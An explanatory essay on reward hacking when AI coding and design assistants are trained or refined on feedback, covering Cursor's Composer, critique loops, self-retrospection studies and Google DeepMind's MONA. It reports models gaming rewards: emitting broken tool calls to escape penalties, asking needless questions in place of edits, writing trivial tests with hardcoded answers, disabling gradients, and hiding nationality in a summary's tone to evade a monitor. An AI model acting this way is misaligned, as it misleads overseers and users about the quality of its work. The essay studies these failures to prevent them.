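Developers implicitly grade a coding assistant's work when they keep its code, delete it or complain about it. Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in assistant, uses these reactions to train its own model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the method and two reward hacks it produced.

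Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated coding sessions. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes environments that closely copy the real product, with the same tools and similar tasks. The user is much harder to simulate than the computer. A second model can play the user, but its mistakes then become part of the training. Training on live sessions avoids this problem because the users are real.

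### The five-hour cycle

In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from customers' sessions with the current version of Composer, converts the customers' reactions into rewards and adjusts all of the model's weights. It then runs the new version on its own tests, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its engineers' coding sessions. If no score has dropped significantly, Cursor releases it to users. The cycle takes about five hours, so the model can change several times in a day.

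The speed keeps the training data current. If the data came from an older version of the policy, an update might keep correcting a habit the policy had already lost. Jackson and colleagues warn that old data makes training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with current data, the signal is so noisy that each update needs a large batch of sessions.

They give no formula for Composer's reward. Shomil Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified one for an earlier Cursor model, Tab, which predicts a developer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the developer accepts with probability p, then

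expected reward for showing a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab therefore earns more reward on average by showing a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25% and staying silent when it is below. After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, developers accepted about 1% more suggestions than before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

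Cursor ran A/B tests of Composer, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. Live training of Composer 1.5 increased the persistence of its edits in users' code by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and cut response delays by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the margin of error or the starting levels, so it's hard to judge how large or certain these improvements are.

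### Broken tool calls

Composer acts through tool calls, which are structured requests for actions such as reading a file or running a command. If a call is invalid, the editor can't carry it out. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data. Composer then learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never receive a negative reward.

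A hypothetical example shows why broken calls could increase the policy's reward. If a success earns +1 and a failure −1, a task that the policy completes 20% of the time has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A broken call is better because it adds neither reward nor penalty. On a task that the policy completes 90% of the time, a broken call would lower the expected reward, since an honest attempt earns +0.8 on average.

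Broken calls can become more common even when they are left out of training and so never directly reinforced. On hard tasks, the updates repeatedly lower the probability of honest attempts. The probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1, so other outputs, including broken calls, become more likely. On easy tasks, the updates raise the probability of honest attempts, which makes broken calls less likely. This process could produce the same pattern without any plan, although Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate.

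Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also loses 1 point, an honest attempt at the hard task is again the better choice, at −0.6.

Other rules that exclude attempts from scoring could create a similar way to avoid low scores. Some developers ignore attempts that exceed a maximum length, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites earlier work in which this made outputs grow too quickly. That growth is consistent with models running over the limit to avoid low scores, although it may have other causes. Cursor tried the rule at small scale, saw no benefit and left it out.

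### Questions in place of edits

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and a bad edit could lower the reward. Composer wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky.

Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests and to avoid editing too eagerly. But Jackson and colleagues write that, because of a quirk in the reward function, "the incentive never reverses". They don't explain the quirk, but Tab's formula can illustrate what one might look like. Without the 0.75 for accepted suggestions, the expected reward for showing a suggestion with probability p of acceptance would be −0.25(1 − p), which is below zero unless acceptance is certain. Tab would then be rewarded more for staying silent whenever there was any risk of rejection, whereas under its actual formula this is true only when the chance of acceptance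 is below 25%.

While monitoring Composer, Cursor noticed that its rate of editing was falling and changed the reward function, which stabilised the rate. Without this change, the policy would have made far fewer edits. Cursor hasn't described the new function.

A clarifying question is a request for mid-task feedback, and it has a cost. Asking helps the user if

chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong edit > cost of answering

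Suppose a wrong edit wastes ten minutes of a developer's time and answering a question takes one. If a request has two equally likely meanings, guessing wastes five minutes on average, so asking saves four minutes. If the chance of misreading the request is only 5%, guessing wastes half a minute on average, so asking takes more time than it saves. A reward with no penalty for questions favours asking in both cases. An assistant can therefore game the score by asking for feedback, even though users often want it to ask.

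It is also hard to spot in a single session. A question like "Should users be able to restore deleted records?" might prevent a serious mistake or put off difficult work. The pattern across many sessions is more informative, particularly if the policy asks more questions when tasks are difficult but clear. Cursor has separate tests for how Composer handles ambiguous prompts and whether it edits code when a user has only asked a question. A policy that never edited anything could do well on the second test, so developers also need to check that it does the work when the request is clear.

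This hack could improve one of Cursor's A/B results. Suppose 80 of 100 edits are safe and 20 are risky. If users keep 90% of the safe edits and half of the risky ones, they keep 82% overall. If the policy asks questions instead of making the risky edits, the figure rises to 90%, even though the code is no better. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether this was happening during the A/B test, so some of the 2.28% improvement could have come from fewer risky edits.

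A measure of total output would be less vulnerable. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company evaluates Copilot partly by how many suggested characters developers accept and keep, and by how often Copilot shows a suggestion. Withholding edits would lower both. But counting characters favours longer code.

### Whether users expose the hacks

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a policy more to exploit, because every step from collecting the data to calculating the reward can have a flaw. But they argue that live training also makes hacking easier to catch. In a simulation, a policy that cheats gets a higher score. Real users need working code and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack in effect alerts developers to a problem, as a bug report would.

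Live use removes some opportunities for reward hacking. When a developer brings a new problem, there are usually no hidden tests for the model to find and no published fix for it to copy. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes detect a simulated environment and try tricks there. Training on real sessions should give less reward to tricks that work only in a simulator.

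But the argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, as Jackson and colleagues say themselves. If it does, raising the reward makes the model better by definition. Both hacks arose because the reward did not capture what users wanted. A user who received a broken tool call might well have complained, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the complaint could not count against the policy. A user who received an unnecessary question may have just answered it instead of complaining.

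Cursor says its own monitoring caught the unnecessary questions, and doesn't report that user complaints exposed either hack. The Indian Express's *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Cursor also used automated monitoring tools to find reward hacking in the artificial tasks it used to train a later version.

Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a security flaw discovered a month later cannot affect that reward. An edit may stay in the code because it is good or because nobody has looked at it closely. Training on approval can also reinforce the wrong quality, as it probably did in OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update.

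All of this evidence comes from Cursor's descriptions of its own product, and Cursor had a large commercial interest in that product's reputation. In April 2026, SpaceX announced plans to buy the company for $60 billion. The accounts of the two hacks are still fairly credible because they reveal mistakes that Cursor could have kept quiet. The claim that users restrain hacking has much less support. Testing it would require comparing hacking rates under live and simulated training, and Jackson and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

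### What developers' replies contain

*The Verification Horizon*, published in June 2026, describes in more detail what a model can learn from users' reactions. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 conversations in which senior software engineers at its own company used a coding assistant for daily work. Half of the conversations ended within three rounds. A round is one message from the developer and the assistant's full response.

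Qwen-Plus, acting as a judge, labelled each reply by the reaction it expressed to the assistant's previous response. The judge had to cite the developer's words as evidence and lean towards "neutral" when the meaning was unclear. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied developers tended to move on to the next request without comment, so many of the neutral replies probably came from satisfied developers. The judge had high confidence in 81.8% of its negative labels but only 18.7% of its neutral ones.

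Of the negative replies, 56.6% concerned faulty execution and 21.1% concerned misunderstood requests. Only 4.9% concerned inefficiency, which amounts to about 1% of all replies. This category includes complaints about needless pauses, such as one developer's instruction to the assistant, "Do NOT wait for me."

These proportions would make a simple reward easy to game. If a positive reply earned +1, a negative one −1 and a neutral one 0, the average response would earn 0.035 − 0.200 = −0.165, so any response that reliably drew a neutral reply would beat the average. The judge is instructed to count a plain answer to the assistant's own question as neutral, so a policy trained live on this reward could improve its score by asking more questions, much as Composer did.

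The Qwen Team instead trained its model on stored conversations, dividing the assistant's side of each one into spans. A span normally covers the whole response to one request and takes its label from the developer's next reply. If the developer objects that a list is in the wrong order, the entire response gets a negative label, including any correct parts. This is more precise than one label for the whole conversation but much less precise than a label for each line of code.

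The training method, Span-KTO, compares the new model with a frozen copy of the original:

span score = sum over the span's tokens of (log-probability under the new model − log-probability under the original)

A span that has become twice as probable has a score of about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Training pushes the scores of positive spans above a running average of these scores and the scores of negative spans below it. The model learns neutral spans by ordinary imitation.

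The team compared Span-KTO with plain imitation, which ignores the labels and copies every response equally. Span-KTO scored higher on all five benchmarks. It scored 59.8% versus 54.2% on SWE-bench Verified, 28.1% versus 14.8% on Aone-bench (an internal set of software tasks), and 67.4% versus 62.3% on OctoBench, which tests how well an agent follows instructions in a large project. It also scored 7.8 points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual and did better on SWE-bench Pro.

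A simpler method kept imitation but gave the negative spans less weight. Plain imitation averaged 41.8% across the three SWE-bench sets. Reducing the weight of negative spans to 0.8, with a slightly higher weight for positive ones, raised the average to 44.4%. Reducing it to 0.5 lowered the average to 35.1%, and dropping the negative spans gave 37.2%. Responses that developers rejected evidently still contained a lot of useful work, which is to be expected because a single fault can give the whole response a negative label.

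The team also reports that 98.9% of the developers' evaluations were reasonable. That figure is weak evidence because it comes from the same judge that labelled the replies. The judge's instructions include an example of a developer who glances at a function and approves it, although the function would call itself forever. The judge should label that reply positive but mark the approval as unreasonable, so that training doesn't treat the function as a good example. This works only if the judge recognises a bug that the developer missed.

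The benchmark gains are good evidence that developers' replies contain useful information about quality. But they don't show whether a policy would learn to exploit those replies, because the conversations were already complete when training began. The policy couldn't ask users questions, so it had no chance to discover that questions draw fewer complaints. The Qwen Team describes learning from feedback during live use as future work, so Cursor's two hacks remain the more direct evidence of what can go wrong in live use.

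### Rarer feedback on longer tasks

Most interactions with Composer are still short. Jackson and colleagues expect that as assistants take on longer background jobs, users will return only every few hours, or less often. Feedback would then be less frequent but "crisper", because users would judge a complete result rather than a single edit.

Checking a complete result can reveal faults that are not visible in separate edits, such as two features that work alone but fail together. It also takes more work, and a single verdict on hundreds of actions does little to show which ones were at fault. Cursor addressed the problem of locating faulty actions when training Composer 2.5 by using short corrective hints at the points where the model went wrong.

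Longer tasks also fit poorly with a five-hour cycle. Cursor could replace the policy twice during a twelve-hour task, so the user's verdict would apply to an outdated version. Clarifying questions would also cause longer delays, since a job might sit idle for hours until the user came back to answer.

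## Critique between drafts while the model works

Cursor's users react to a finished suggestion, and training then changes the model's weights. Critique can also come between drafts, with one model writing a draft, a second criticising it, and the first writing another. The weights stay the same, so the critique affects only the current piece of work.

A flawed score can still distort the drafts in two ways. The model reads the critic's scores and comments before writing the next draft, so it can tailor that draft to whatever the critic rates highly. The system may also keep the highest-scoring draft, which could have won because it was good or because the critic overrated it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats changes to weights, selection among outputs and changes to prompts as three routes to the same failure.

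Selection can only pick from drafts that the model happens to write. If a trick turns up in one draft in 1,000, the chance that it appears among 15 independent drafts is

1 − 0.999¹⁵ ≈ 1.5%

A written critique can have a stronger effect, because it can ask for the very feature that the critic overrates.

### Anthropic's design experiment

In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of getting Claude to design better web pages. Without special instructions, Claude tended to produce safe, predictable layouts. When it evaluated its own work, it praised pages that were plainly mediocre. The engineer therefore split the job between two agents, a generator and an evaluator. The evaluator also tended to grade generously, but making it sceptical was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

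Both agents received the same four criteria:

| Criterion | What the evaluator looks for |
|---|---|
| Design quality | Colours, type, layout and images that form a coherent whole |
| Originality | Deliberate choices instead of stock components or clichés such as purple gradients over white cards |
| Craft | Consistent spacing, readable contrast and a clear hierarchy of text |
| Functionality | Whether users can understand the page and complete tasks without guessing |

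The engineer gave more weight to the first two because Claude already did well on the others. Scored examples aligned the evaluator with the engineer's taste and made its scores drift less from round to round.

In each round, the evaluator browsed the live page, much like the interactive judges used in training, then scored it and wrote a detailed critique. The generator then refined the design or, if the scores were not improving, tried a different style. A run had 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours.

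Scores generally rose before levelling off, and later versions tended to be better, but the engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. The designs also tended to become more complex as the generator responded to criticism. In one run, the generator had produced a polished but unsurprising landing page for a Dutch art museum by the ninth round. In the tenth, it scrapped the page and built a three-dimensional gallery with paintings on the walls and doorways between the rooms.

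Phrases in the criteria such as "the best designs are museum quality" also pushed the designs towards one particular look. Both agents read the criteria, so the phrase could have had this effect through the generator's instructions, the evaluator's scores or both. First drafts were already noticeably better than pages made without the criteria, so some of the improvement came before any critique. Scoring originality one page at a time can miss convergence on one look, because a page may look original beside ordinary websites and still resemble every other page that the system makes.

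### Building whole applications

The engineer then used the same approach for complete applications, adding a planner that expanded a short request into a full specification. The generator built one feature at a time. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator together set the criteria for finished work, and one stage had 27. The evaluator clicked through the running application, and a stage failed if any score fell below its threshold.

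One request was for a program to make retro video games. A single Claude Opus 4.5 agent produced an application that looked about right, but the game characters did not respond to input. The full system cost more than 20 times as much and produced a playable game, although a character could sink into a platform and one level had a wall too high to jump.

This is one engineer's report of an uncontrolled comparison, with one run of each system. Besides an evaluator, the full system had a planner, written agreements, a design guide and a far larger budget than the single agent. To isolate the effect of critique, someone would have to run the full system without the evaluator, or give the single agent the same budget.

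The evaluator was also unreliable at first. It found real faults, then concluded that they didn't matter and approved the work. The Qwen Team's reviewing agent had excused failures in a similar way. The engineer read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgments that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. It took several rounds of this before the grading seemed reasonable. Even then, the evaluator missed bugs in features it had not explored thoroughly.

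Tuning a judge on a few cases can make it seem more accurate than it is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge's instructions on 15 software projects until it agreed with human labels on 80% of them. On the full set of 54 projects, it agreed on 51.9%. If the 15 are among the 54, it agreed on about 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

The engineer later repeated the work with a newer model, Opus 4.6, and moved the evaluator's checks to the end of the build. One build, a music production program, took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and, in its next round, that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound. But on tasks that the newer model could handle alone, the engineer judged the evaluator an unnecessary expense.

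### Inflated scores in essay editing

The earlier paper *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared a critic's scores with independent human scores over several drafts, starting from 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a model was the critic, which scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and another copy revised the essay. They repeated this for five rounds. The model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in some runs and GPT-4 in others.

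Human graders scored the essays with the same rubric as the judge, so differences between their scores and the judge's can't come from different written criteria. Three people graded each version, and nobody graded two versions from the same run.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. In one sample run, the judge's feedback was to reflect more deeply on the essay's broader implications. The writer made small wording changes and added two closing sentences that stated the lesson, and the judge raised its score for depth from 7 to 9.

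The team also had a fresh copy of the model grade each version without seeing the earlier conversation. Its scores stayed close to the human scores, so the inflation depended on the judge having taken part in the editing, not simply on the judge being a language model.

Pan and colleagues varied how many earlier rounds the writer and judge copies could each read, to find out what widened the gap. The gap was clear when both could read one earlier round, and larger when both could read three. When one could read more than the other, the gap was not statistically significant. They suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way. But each setting had only 23 essays, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller gap.

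GPT-4's scores were less inflated, and human graders liked its later drafts better. Both models are now old. The writer and judge were always copies of the same model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge from another company would have avoided the problem.

Researchers call this in-context reward hacking because it happens within a conversation, without training. In another 2024 paper, Alexander Pan and colleagues used the term for a somewhat different failure. Jane Pan and colleagues, who ran the essay study, report that a model in that experiment revised tweets to attract more engagement, and the tweets also became more toxic. The toxicity was outside what the score measured, whereas the essay judge overrated the quality it was supposed to measure. *Honesty to Subterfuge*, also from 2024, found that GPT-4o and OpenAI's early o1 models could game specifications after reflecting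 on their previous attempts, without any change to their weights.

### Later tests on web pages and games

Sansford, Law and colleagues (2026) tested critique on a larger scale in *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation*, using 600 requests from WebDev Arena. A vision model criticised a screenshot of each page, a second critic turned the comments into advice about the code, and the generator revised the page. After each of three rounds, a judge gave the page four scores from 1 to 10, two based on the screenshot and two on the code. The table gives the average of the four.

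| Generator | First draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Highest-scoring version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.24 | 5.56 | 5.64 | 5.69 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.44 | 7.71 | 7.82 | 7.86 | 8.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.58 | 7.96 | 8.02 | 8.05 | 8.40 |

Most of the gain came in the first round. When the small Qwen-based model revised its pages without critique, its score rose only to 5.32, so the critique accounted for some of the gain. But three rounds with Sonnet 4.5 used about 20 times as many tokens as its first draft and raised the score by 6.1%.

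The paper's main claim, an improvement of up to 17.8%, comes from the last column, which gives the score of the best version. The small model's third-round pages scored only 8.7% higher than its first drafts. The 17.8% figure is too high because the same judge chose the best version and supplied its score. If four versions were equally good and the judge's scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest score would be about 0.5 points too high on average, which is roughly the difference between the small model's last two columns. With Sonnet 4.5, a revised page scored best on 86% of tasks, but chance alone would produce 75% if all four versions were equally good.

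No people judged the refined pages. The judge had agreed with human votes on 69.5% of 200 earlier comparisons, which is useful but leaves room for a bias that critique could exploit. The generator also had instructions to avoid pop-ups and make everything visible in one screenshot. These instructions suit a critic that sees only screenshots, but as a result the experiment provides little evidence about whether controls work.

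The small model's code quality score fell from 4.92 to 4.76 over the three rounds, while its appearance score rose from 6.16 to 6.80. Sansford and colleagues attribute the decline to the critic's instructions, which put visible problems ahead of the code. The two Claude models' code scores rose with the same kind of critique, so a stronger generator may be able to improve a page's appearance without making its code worse.

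In *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used separate systems for critique and final scoring. One agent played browser games written by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and listed their problems, and the model then revised the games. A benchmark with its own playing agent scored the results. Over 156 requests, the average score out of 100 rose from 68.8 to 71.5 and then 75.2, before falling to 74.2 in the third round, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. The score for working gameplay rose from 56.1 to 62.8 and ended at 62.1. These gains are better evidence of real improvement than if the critic had also assigned the final score, although both systems rely on models.

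The same critique helped less with a version of the model that the team had already trained with the browsing agent's scores. Three rounds raised its appearance score from 87.5 to 91.1, but its gameplay score fell slightly, from 63.2 to 62.7. The model may already have learned most of what this critic could teach it about gameplay, or the critic may have been unable to find the remaining faults.

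### Asking an agent to check itself for hacking

Critique can also target reward hacking directly. Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which they later reprinted as an appendix to *SpecBench*. Their agents improved programs over 100 steps, guided by a public score. The researchers used a private score to check whether the improvements were useful.

For 43 GPU kernel tasks, the public score was the speedup of the kernel alone, and the private score was the speed of training a whole model with that kernel. For 10 algorithm tasks, such as scheduling and packing, the public score used a small set of test cases and the private score used the full set. A run counted as hacking if the public score improved and the private one did not.

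Some agents also used "retrospection", in which the model reviewed the history of its changes and scores to assess whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it flagged exploitation, later prompts included the warning. The team triggered these reviews at random after 10%, 15% or 20% of steps, or whenever the public score reached a new best. The table averages the results for Gemini-3-Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude-Opus-4.5.

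| When the agent reviewed its work | Hacking rate, kernels | Hacking rate, algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| At each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Two kinds of trigger reduced hacking on kernels by 17 to 19 points, but neither gave a clear benefit on algorithms. Reviewing every new best score apparently made hacking much more common on algorithms. Among the random triggers, which correspond to about 10, 15 and 20 reviews per run, 15 helped and 20 did not, for no obvious reason. Some of this variation is probably chance, especially with only ten algorithm tasks. The results give little reason to rely on retrospection, though they don't establish that it makes hacking worse.

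As in *SpecBench*, the definition of hacking includes some honest work. A faster kernel may take up too little of the training time to make a measurable difference, in which case there is no exploit for a reviewing agent to find. Other cases were harmful shortcuts, such as disabling the gradients that training needs. The high rates therefore measure how often the public score misled the researchers rather than how often the agents cheated.

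The gap between the public and private scores widened as the agents took more steps. On kernel tasks, the share with an improved public score exceeded the share with an improved private score by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and 57.8 after 100. Zhao and colleagues infer that the agents made most of their legitimate gains early and increasingly exploited the public score later.

How an agent organises its search may also matter. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) ran a similar test on successive versions of an agent whose code a system had repeatedly rewritten. The original agent hacked on 55% of 38 combinations of kernel and training task, a later version on 39% and the last on 32%. A human-tuned agent also hacked on 39%. It is unclear from the experiment which rewrites caused the decline, and the first and last agents differ by only nine combinations.

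### When critique helps

Critique is most useful when it gives the writer new evidence. The evaluator that tried the record button found a specific fault that the generator could fix. Retrospection gave the agents no new test and left the public score unchanged, so they could only reconsider changes that had already done well on that score.

The evidence also has to be correct, because a model that readily follows criticism will follow mistaken criticism too. In an example from *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (2026), a model received a failed test as feedback, but the test was wrong. The model changed its program to pass that test, and the new version passed only one of the hidden tests.

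Critique increases optimization against a flawed score when it shows the writer what the judge likes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an automatic system that revised the prompt of a model that looked for defects and explained its findings. The judge of those explanations favoured certain keywords, so the system added an instruction to begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of them. In what appears to be the same case, Wahi reports that the judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in identifying defects did not change.

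That trick would have affected every later task that used the prompt, whereas an inflated essay score affects one essay. But a person can read a prompt and delete the offending passage, which isn't possible with a habit stored in a model's weights.

Extra rounds of critique are worthwhile only while someone outside the exchange still prefers the newer draft. In the essay experiment, one more grading per draft by a fresh copy of the same model was enough to reveal the inflated scores. For design, where tastes differ, a person can compare the saved versions and choose one from a middle round.

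## Training on feedback for each step

Mid-task feedback during training changes how the policy behaves on later tasks, unlike critique between drafts. Developers use it partly because basic GRPO assigns the same advantage to every step of an attempt. TechTalks' *How Cursor’s Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) describes an agent that makes ten tool calls and fails only because one of them is to a tool that doesn't exist. Training on the final score then discourages the sound steps too.

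The alternative, which researchers call process supervision, is to reward each step as well:

total reward = sum of the step rewards + final reward

Step rewards can locate mistakes more precisely, but a policy may collect them without finishing the task. In a hypothetical example, a coding agent earns 1 for a working program and 0.1 each time it runs the tests after an edit. An agent that fixes the bug after two test runs and stops earns 1.2. An agent that makes 20 pointless edits and runs the tests after each one earns 2.0 without fixing the bug. The boat in Coast Runners similarly collected rewards by circling the green blocks.

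A smaller bonus only partly solves the problem. At 0.02 per test run, the pointless edits earn 0.4 and the real fix earns 1.04. But on a task so hard that honest attempts succeed only one time in five, an honest attempt with two test runs earns 0.24 on average, so the pointless edits again earn more.

Another remedy is to pay for good steps only when the result is right. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, do this when they train a judge to look up evidence before it compares two long answers:

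reward = 1 + λ × (score for choosing suitable tools) if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0

The factor λ sets how much the choice of tools counts. Under the same rule, an agent that failed would earn nothing for the 20 pointless edits. However, the rule would still reward padding, because an agent that could fix the program would earn more by running the tests 20 times (1.4) than twice (1.04).

### MONA and the test-writing task

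An early step can also make a later reward easier to earn. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this, because it values an action by its own reward plus the rewards that follow. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to cut that link. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An overseer, which can be a person, a model or a hand-written rule, rates each action by how useful it seems for the rest of the task. Training then uses that rating and ignores all later rewards:

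ordinary value of an action = its reward + expected later rewards

MONA value of an action = its reward + the overseer's approval

A small change to the software splits each attempt into single steps and trains on each step as if it were a complete attempt. The policy can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer considers useful.

The team's main test was a coding task with two steps. The policy, Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The policy then wrote a program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for every character of code. The test score counted a tenth as much as the code score. The researchers trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation,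 and ran each method ten times.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both methods had improved the code, but ordinary training was already producing narrower tests. For a problem that involved capitalising the first and last letters of every word in a text, the ordinary policy's tests contained only single words and an empty text, while the MONA policy's tests included whole sentences.

By about step 500, the ordinary policy was hacking openly. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the input unchanged. A program that sorted the list would have been eight characters longer and lost 0.016 points for length. Later in training, the policy usually repeated one test ten times and wrote a program that always returned that test's expected answer.

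Ordinary training earned more reward than MONA, but its programs did badly on held-out tests, and MONA's did better. The paper plots these scores as curves without giving final percentages, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

A simple calculation, leaving out the length penalty, explains the result. Suppose the policy can pass 70% of a thorough set of tests and 100% of a trivial set, and both sets earn the full 0.1 for correctness. The total reward is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 with thorough tests and 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 with trivial ones. Ordinary training therefore favours trivial tests, whereas MONA favours neither because it counts only the 0.1 that each set earns by itself.

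This also means that MONA did not reward thorough tests. It mostly kept the model from losing its existing habit of writing them. If thorough tests contain more mistakes, MONA might slightly favour simple ones, because the judge gives a valid test with a wrong answer 0.3 instead of 1. A policy that wrote poor tests from the start might not improve much.

The experiment was also artificial in that the researchers told Gemini it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. Gemini already solved such problems well, and this instruction left room for improvement. Farquhar and colleagues think it affected what the policy explored. They report that without it, ordinary training still led to the hack and MONA still avoided it, but the model learned nothing new from MONA.

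### What MONA cannot prevent

MONA does not stop a hack that takes only one step. In a companion blog post, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that the policy sometimes wrote a long chain of conditions that recognised each test and returned its expected answer. The length penalty ultimately made this not worthwhile, since 300 extra characters would lose 0.6 points. The same penalty had made returning a list unsorted earn a slightly higher reward.

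A policy also still gains by making a step look more useful than it is. If the overseer sees only a screenshot, a settings page with switches that do nothing can win approval in a single step, and MONA will reinforce that step like any other approved step. One reader of the blog post objected that long training would produce actions that please the judges and achieve little. Someone replied that an overseer who sees the history of the attempt is unlikely to repeat the same mistake at every step. That is plausible for an error like approving a wrong click on a website, but less so for a consistent bias, such as a preference for elaborate code.

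Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. In software, that might be one feature. But features that work separately can fail when combined, as they did in the *SpecBench* databases, so the overseer would have to predict how each feature will interact with the others.

MONA can also reduce performance. It doesn't reward a policy for learning a strategy whose value the overseer can't see, even if the strategy is excellent. The paper's example is AlphaGo's Move 37, which at first looked like a blunder. MONA could discourage original designs in the same way, because an unusual layout may look wrong until it is nearly complete. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and advise developers to improve their monitoring first. They intend it for future systems whose hacks people can't recognise.

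Their second experiment tested the limits of monitoring. The policy summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Under ordinary training, the policy conveyed nationality through the summary's tone, which was gloomier for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and its decisions became almost perfect. The policy trained with MONA reached roughly the 70% accuracy that was possible without nationality.

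The paper warns that training against a monitor can teach a policy to evade it, but this experiment supports that warning less than it might seem to. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the policy still conveyed nationality through tone. The researchers think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before training. The final reward was enough to teach the policy to signal nationality through tone, whether or not the monitor discouraged mentioning it openly.

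### How the overseer reaches its approval

MONA works only if the overseer judges an action by how promising it seems, not by how the attempt turns out. Farquhar and colleagues tested the alternative by having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary and using the result as the approval score. The policy learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to take nationality into account, and the hack returned. This restriction is serious because a convenient way to score steps automatically is to complete the task from each step and check the result.

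The team used a simpler environment to study longer attempts. An agent in a small grid has to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole for double the reward. The agent blocked the camera more often when training took more future steps into account, so a short horizon prevents the hack. The approval score teaches the agent to do something useful, and when the team removed it, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all.

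Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect approval in this environment with approval that a model had learned:

approval = predicted probability of intended behaviour − predicted probability of hacking

| Training | Attempts with hacking | Attempts with intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
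| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the original team released, so they are not an independent replication. In the third row, the agent usually failed the task. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the learned approval may have been poor or the training may have been too short. The absence of hacking is also weak evidence, since an agent that rarely gets one box into the hole has little chance of getting two in.

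Another drawback of the learned overseer is that it was trained on examples labelled as intended or hacked, so somebody had to recognise the hack beforehand. MONA is attractive mainly because it doesn't require anyone to do this.

### Repairing the reward with human comparisons

People can also correct the step rewards themselves and leave the rest of training unchanged. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, begin with a reward function that a person has written and learn a correction for each step:

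repaired reward = original reward + correction

The method repeats four operations:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Pair its attempts with attempts by a reference policy, such as a simple set of rules.
3. Ask a person which attempt in each pair is better.
4. Fit the correction to those choices, and start again with the repaired reward.

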